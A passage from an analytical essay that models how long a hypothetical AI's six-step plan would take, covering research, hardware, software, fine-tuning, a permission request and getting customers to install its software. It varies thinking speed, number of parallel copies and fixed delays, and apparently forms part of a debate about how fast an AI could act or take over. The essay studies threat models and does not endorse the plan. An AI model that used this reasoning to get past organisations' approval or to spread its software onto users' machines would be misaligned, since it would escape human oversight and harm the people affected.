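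If the plan also needs no new hardware or fine-tuning, steps B and D disappear and the total at s = 100 falls to 170.5 hours. Having the hardware from the start would give the same total, since the fine-tuning would then finish at hour 87, well before the software is ready. In both cases, the longest remaining wait is the 100 hours of running tests.

| Version of the plan | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Instant thinking |
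|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named organisation | 1,448 hours | 503 hours | 408.5 hours | 398 hours |
| Named organisation, no B or D | 1,448 hours | 503 hours | 408.5 hours | 398 hours |
| Any organisation | 1,210 hours | 301 hours | 255 hours | 250 hours |
| Any organisation, no B or D | 1,210 hours | 265 hours | 170.5 hours | 160 hours |

The first two rows are identical. Skipping new hardware and fine-tuning saves no time as long as the plan still has to wait for the named organisation, because both steps can be finished during that wait.

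The choice of route can matter more than thinking speed. An AI with s = 10 finishes the last version of the plan in 265 hours, while an AI that thinks instantly needs 398 hours for the first. An AI with s = 4.4 would also need 398 hours for the last version. Switching from the first version to the last cuts the total time by 16 per cent for a planner at human speed and by 58 per cent at s = 100.

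Epoch AI's newsletter argues that if a billion AIs at the level of top experts could build something within a few years, much smarter ones surely could too, even though nobody knows how to model them. By the same reasoning, a smarter AI with the same speed and resources would need at most 408.5 hours. It could take less time if it found a route that isn't in the table.

### Waits that run side by side

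If the six steps ran one after another, the plan would take 601 hours at s = 100. Running the two chains at the same time saves 193 hours. An AI could save more by starting some waits early.

The organisation may only need a description of the software, which the AI could write as soon as the research is done. Step E would then run alongside C instead of after it. The longest chain would become A-E-F, which takes 302.5 hours at s = 100, a saving of 106 hours. Keeping the original order and making the AI's thinking instant would save only 10.5 hours. If the finished software differs from the description, the AI can send a new request at hour 120 and return to the original schedule, provided the organisation doesn't impose a longer wait because the request changed.

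Applying for hardware early would not shorten the original plan, since the hardware chain already has 153 hours to spare. In the version where any organisation will do, starting B at the beginning cuts the total from 255 to 241 hours, but the AI has to order hardware before it has learned from its research what it needs.

A plan can also lose time through poor scheduling. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts the parts of a job into layers and goes through the layers in order. The parts of one layer depend only on earlier layers, so they can run at the same time. In the invented plan, B and C would form one layer and D and E the next. At s = 100, the software is ready at hour 120 and the hardware at hour 134. The request to the organisation would wait for the hardware, though it needs only the software, and so go out 14 hours late. The plan would take 423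 hours. The loss is small here, but it grows with the difference between the waits in a layer.

When a plan has to wait for a fixed date instead of a fixed length of time, the time saved by thinking faster depends mostly on whether the planner can meet an earlier date. Suppose the organisation decides only at meetings, the first at hour 400 of the plan and the others every 30 days after that. The AI is ready for the first meeting at both s = 10 and s = 100, so the tenfold increase in speed shortens the plan by only two hours, from 450 to 448. A planner at human speed has the request ready at hour 1,140, misses the second meeting by 20 hours and finishes at hour 1,908. Thinking 2 per cent faster would have saved that planner 30 days.

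### Thinking more to wait less

The If Anyone Builds It essay *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes the best case that a fast AI would wait much less than these totals suggest. It accepts that faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the waits, but argues that a clever mind would use the extra thinking to avoid some of them.

It lists several ways to do this. Existing observations may already contain the answer, making a test unnecessary. A quicker test may be as reliable as a slow one, or many quick, unreliable tests may be reliable enough when combined. One complicated test can answer several questions if the AI puts in the work to untangle the results. An AI can also prepare for each of its ten best guesses instead of running a test.

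Engineers already behave this way when tests are expensive. They run unfinished software constantly and fix whatever breaks, but they work on a space probe until it is right because they can't easily launch another. An AI with s = 100 has good reason to take the same care with its software, because the 100 hours of software tests in step C would last as long for it as 10,000 hours, or more than a year, would for a person.

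In the invented plan, doubling the thinking in step C might halve the time for tests. At s = 100, the extra thinking would take 6 hours and save 50 hours of testing, so the plan would take 364.5 hours. The extra thinking shortens the plan only if s is above 12. At human speed, it would make the plan 550 hours longer.

The same method works for step E only if the organisation's reply is information. If the reply only tells the AI which of ten versions of the software to release, the AI can write software that works in all ten cases instead of waiting, and the plan takes 255 hours. The essay's examples are mostly experiments, where a correct prediction is nearly as good as the result. But if the reply is a permission, correctly predicting a yes doesn't give the AI whatever the organisation controls, so the AI still has to wait.

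### More copies of the AI

Extra copies shorten only the thinking they can divide among themselves, a limit Trammell describes for research. In step C, ten copies that shared the work perfectly would cut the thinking from 600 hours to 60 at human speed, and the whole plan from 1,448 hours to 908. At s = 100, they would cut the thinking in that step from 6 hours to 36 minutes, and the plan from 408.5 hours to 403. All the thinking on the critical path takes 10.5 hours at that speed, so no number of copies could save more than that by thinking in parallel.

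Real copies don't share work perfectly. Lin and colleagues point out that existing systems with several agents in parallel are often slower than a single agent. They give the time for a set of parallel tasks as

time of the slowest worker + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time workers spend rediscovering information the coordinating agent already has, such as decisions it made while planning. Alignment is the time it takes to make their results fit together, for instance when two workers have given the same thing different names. Dividing the work saves time only if this sum is smaller than the time one agent would need to do all the tasks in turn.

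The paper's own system reduces both problems. Each worker starts with a copy of the coordinator's conversation, and the coordinator writes down shared conventions before dividing the work. Over nine tasks, the system finished 2.6 times faster on average than Claude Code. If all the thinking on the critical path sped up by the same factor, the invented plan would shrink from 1,448 hours to 802 at human speed, but only from 408.5 to 402 at s = 100.

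One agent may be a better choice than several for some kinds of thinking. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token* (2026) compared the accuracy of one agent with that of five arrangements of several agents on questions that take more than one step of reasoning. With the same total amount of thinking, the single agent did as well or better, unless it had trouble using the text it was given. The paper didn't compare duration, so several agents might still have finished sooner.

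An AI that plans its own work also has to estimate these durations, and current models are bad at it. According to Lin's team, models tend to give the time a human engineer would need, and may even judge the quicker of two tasks to be slower. The team therefore asks the model how much text each task will require, which it predicts more reliably. This measure leaves out the time spent on tools and outside services, which would be 97 per cent of the invented plan's duration at s = 100.

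### Measured delays in place of invented ones

The delays in earlier sections give a low and a high value for each step's fixed time. The next table shows the totals at s = 100 when one step takes its low or high value and the others keep their invented values.

| Step | Low fixed time | High fixed time | Plan with low value | Plan with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research | 0.4 hours | 108 hours | 399 hours | 506.5 hours |
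| B: computing power | 0.1 hours | 1,344 hours | 408.5 hours | 1,479 hours |
| C: software | 0.6 hours | 162 hours | 309 hours | 470.5 hours |
| D: new or adapted model | 0.5 hours | 2,160 hours | 408.5 hours | 2,343 hours |
| E: reply | 0.8 hours | 936 hours | 255 hours | 1,104.5 hours |
| F: installation | 1.3 hours | 1,032 hours | 362 hours | 1,392.5 hours |

The values for steps A and C come from the share of time that agents spent outside the model, which ranged from 1 to 73 per cent. These shares were converted into hours by assuming that the agents in those studies thought ten times faster than a person. At that speed, step A would take 40 hours of thinking and step C would take 60. This is the roughest conversion in the table, but it has little effect on the totals.

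For computing power, the low value is the few minutes it takes to start an available machine, and the high value is AWS's eight-week limit on booking ahead. For step D, the low value is 27 minutes of fine-tuning on 64 chips, and the high value is a 90-day training run, for a plan in which fine-tuning isn't enough.

The low value for a reply is 47 minutes, the typical time for an email. The high value applies if the AI is waiting for a hiring decision. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, surveyed 4,657 members and found that employers took a median of 39 days in 2026 to fill a post below executive level, and 45 days for an executive post. The 39-day median was down from 44 days a year earlier, and SHRM thinks AI tools may be part of the reason. The count runs from the day the employer opens the position to the day a candidate accepts, so someone who applies halfway through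 waits less.

The low value for installation is 78 minutes, the time in which CrowdStrike's update reached its customers' computers. The high value is 43 days, the median time to fix a known security flaw completely in a Verizon study of 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

The low values for B and D don't change the total duration, because neither step is on the critical path, but their high values more than triple it. A forecaster who has found the critical path can therefore ignore evidence that the other steps are shorter than estimated, but not evidence that they are longer.

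The plan changes far more if all six values are low or all six are high.

| Fixed times | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low | 1,053 hours | 108 hours | 13.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Invented | 1,448 hours | 503 hours | 408.5 hours | 398 hours |
| All high | 5,154 hours | 4,695 hours | 4,649 hours | 4,644 hours |

At s = 100, the same six steps take 14 hours with the low fixed times and 194 days with the high ones. The fixed times also affect how much thinking speed matters. Going from s = 10 to s = 100 shortens the plan by seven-eighths with the low values, about a fifth with the invented ones and 1 per cent with the high ones.

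The delays could be longer than the high values. A buyer who needs a large block of new chips may wait a year instead of eight weeks, which would bring the total to about 16 months. If the organisation in step E required a track record as long as the one that earned the XZ Utils contributor direct access to the code, that step alone would take 14 months.

The six values are unlikely to be all low or all high, because they depend on what the AI has at the start. An AI on a large developer's cluster might well have the low values for A to D. But the low value for E assumes a correspondent who already knows the sender, and the low value for F assumes that customers installed the program long ago and let it update itself. An AI with the cluster but neither of these advantages would have the low values for A to D and the high ones for E and F. Its plan would take 82 days at s = 100, and the AI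 would spend all but about 12 hours of that waiting for the organisation to decide and for customers to install the software.
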